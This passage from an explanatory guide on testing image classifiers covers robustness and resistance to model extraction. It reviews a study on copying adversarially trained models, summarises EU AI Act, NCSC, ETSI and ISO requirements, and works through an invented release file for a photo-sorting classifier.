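A team might assume that a model that is harder to fool is also harder to steal. Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022), in *Careful What You Wish For*, found the opposite. They trained classifiers of house numbers, everyday objects and handwritten digits, both with and without adversarial examples, and copied each with the Knockoff Nets method, using full probabilities. Copies of the adversarially trained models were up to 1.2 times as accurate as copies of the ordinary ones. These are the copies' accuracies on house numbers:

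| Queries | Copy of the ordinary model | Copies of eight adversarially trained models |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 57.17% | 59.36% to 65.39% |
| 25,000 | 71.65% | 72.08% to 78.12% |
| 50,000 | 84.29% | 84.07% to 86.76% |

Fidelity rose by similar amounts. The copier benefited mainly by needing fewer queries, since the largest gain fell from about 8 points at the smallest query budget to 2.5 at the largest, where one copy did slightly worse than the copy of the ordinary model.

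Oliynyk and colleagues found that more accurate targets allow higher fidelity, but accuracy can't explain much here, because all nine targets scored between 96.1% and 96.6% on unaltered images. Adversarial training did not reduce accuracy, which is a reason for caution. Khaled and colleagues added prepared adversarial examples to the training set and retrained, whereas the strongest forms of adversarial training generate new attacks against the model throughout training. Their targets may have been less robust than today's best models, on which the effect could be larger or smaller. The experiments also provide little evidence about services that return only labels.

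The copies seemed to inherit some of the target's robustness. That would make a stolen copy a better product, but less useful for preparing attacks if the copier finds it hard to fool. However, Khaled and colleagues partly explain the effect by noting that examples prepared against the target fool the copy less often. Attacking the copy directly would be a harder test of its robustness. They also cite earlier work in which robust models were more vulnerable to membership inference, so robust training may reduce privacy too.

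For these reasons, developers who use adversarial training should rerun the extraction test on the robust version, at several query budgets, rather than rely on the ordinary version's result. They still have no good reason to avoid adversarial training when attacks are a serious threat.

### What laws and standards require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, the 2023 international guidelines for secure AI development and ETSI's standard all deal with attacks on models, but none of them sets a numerical pass mark for robustness or resistance to copying, so a company cannot take its threshold from them.

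Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against adversarial examples and "confidentiality attacks". The article doesn't name model extraction. NIST's classification would put it under confidentiality, but a court might not follow an American taxonomy. Providers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but Article 15 doesn't require them to state its robust accuracy. It also allows providers to achieve robustness through backups and fail-safe plans, which supports judging the whole system and not just the model. Under the same article, the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks for measurement.

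These duties don't apply yet. Under a 2026 amending regulation (available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database), Article 15 applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as certain biometric systems. It applies from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. The Act's general starting date had been 2 August 2026, and the regulation gives late standards and late appointment of national authorities as reasons for the delay. Some products, including machinery and aircraft, come under their own laws, which are due to include similar requirements.

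Most high-risk systems on the market before the relevant date fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. It isn't obvious whether retraining a model with the same architecture counts as a significant design change, which matters a great deal to a team that retrains every week. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15 and in Article 55, which covers general-purpose models.

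Under non-binding 2023 guidelines led by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, developers should release a model only after "appropriate and effective security evaluation" such as benchmarking and red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Developers should also tell users about known limitations and put controls on the query interface to detect and prevent attempts to extract confidential information.

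ETSI's standard builds on those guidelines, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. The standard requires developers who offer an interface to outside customers to limit attacks through it, for example by restricting how fast customers can send queries. It also recommends using independent security testers. If a developer can't remove a threat, it must tell the system's operator, which must tell the users. A company can therefore release a model with a known weakness and still follow the standard, as long as it discloses the weakness and manages the risk. The standard allows for some remaining risk and lets operators choose controls that fit their tolerance for it.

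The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (ISO, 2021) gives an overview of the methods. Part 2 (ISO, 2023) explains how to choose and apply formal methods, which may produce a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. Part 3 will do the same for statistical methods, but ISO lists it as still under development. The stated purpose of Parts 2 and 3 is to guide the choice and use of methods, which is different from deciding what score is good enough.

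prEN 18282, a draft European standard on cybersecurity for AI systems, may provide a more definite test. According to the German standards body DIN's entry for the draft, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), it provides "objective criteria" for judging whether a security measure is adequate. The public could comment until 15 July 2026, and the final text may differ. Until such a standard is in force, a company has to set its own threshold and be ready to justify it to a regulator.

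### A release file for the example classifier

Suppose the company wants to offer version 7 of its invented classifier for sorting customers' photographs. Before testing, it set a minimum of 30% true robust accuracy at the chosen budget, because a wrongly sorted photograph does little harm. While checking every option that customers can use, the testers also found an old interface that still returns confidence scores. The release file might look like this:

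| Result | What it supports | What it leaves unknown | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy: 94.0% (interval about 92 to 96%) | The model is accurate enough to sort photographs | Accuracy on customers' own pictures | Promote |
| Standard suite: 55.0% (52 to 58%) | A baseline for later versions with the same defence | True robustness, since the suite found planted adversarial examples for only 62% of images | Retest every new version; don't use for the minimum |
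| Adapted attack: 41.0% (38 to 44%), with planted examples found for 97% of images | An attacker with full access can cause many errors | What a stronger attack or a larger change could do | Restrict: no uses in which somebody gains from a wrong label |
| Certified accuracy: 33.0% (30 to 36%) | The model just clears the minimum, whatever attacks appear later | Robustness to other kinds of change | Promote |
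| Extraction from labels: 92.0% fidelity for 22,000 queries and $22 | A customer can cheaply build a close copy | How well a better method would do | Restrict: labels only, 1,000 queries a day per account |
| Same training with purchased labels: 88.0% accuracy for $880 | A rival could get within two points of the copy without the company's answers | What a rival with more data could achieve | Promote: preventing theft would protect little revenue |
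| Old interface returns confidence scores | The extraction result doesn't cover every customer | How good a copy made from the scores would be | Fix: switch it off and confirm |
| Attacks prepared on the copy: not run | Nothing yet | How often they would fool version 7 | Retest: run before promotion |

The missing test would be useful even though the adapted attack already had full access to the model. If attacks prepared on the copy worked better than the adapted attack, that would suggest the adapted attack was faulty. If they worked much less often, the company would have a more realistic estimate of what an ordinary customer could do.

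If the last test produces no unexpected results and the old interface has been removed, the company can release version 7 for sorting photographs. Its terms should exclude uses such as checking permits or controlling access to a building. The file should also contain the hash of the tested parameters, the number of versions the team tried, the name of the person who accepted the remaining risk, and a list of changes that would require a new test.

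A carmaker reading the same file would have to reject the model as the sole means of recognising road signs. The upper end of the adapted attack's interval is only 44%, and the certificate covers only small changes to a digital image, so the file contains no evidence about a sticker on a real sign.
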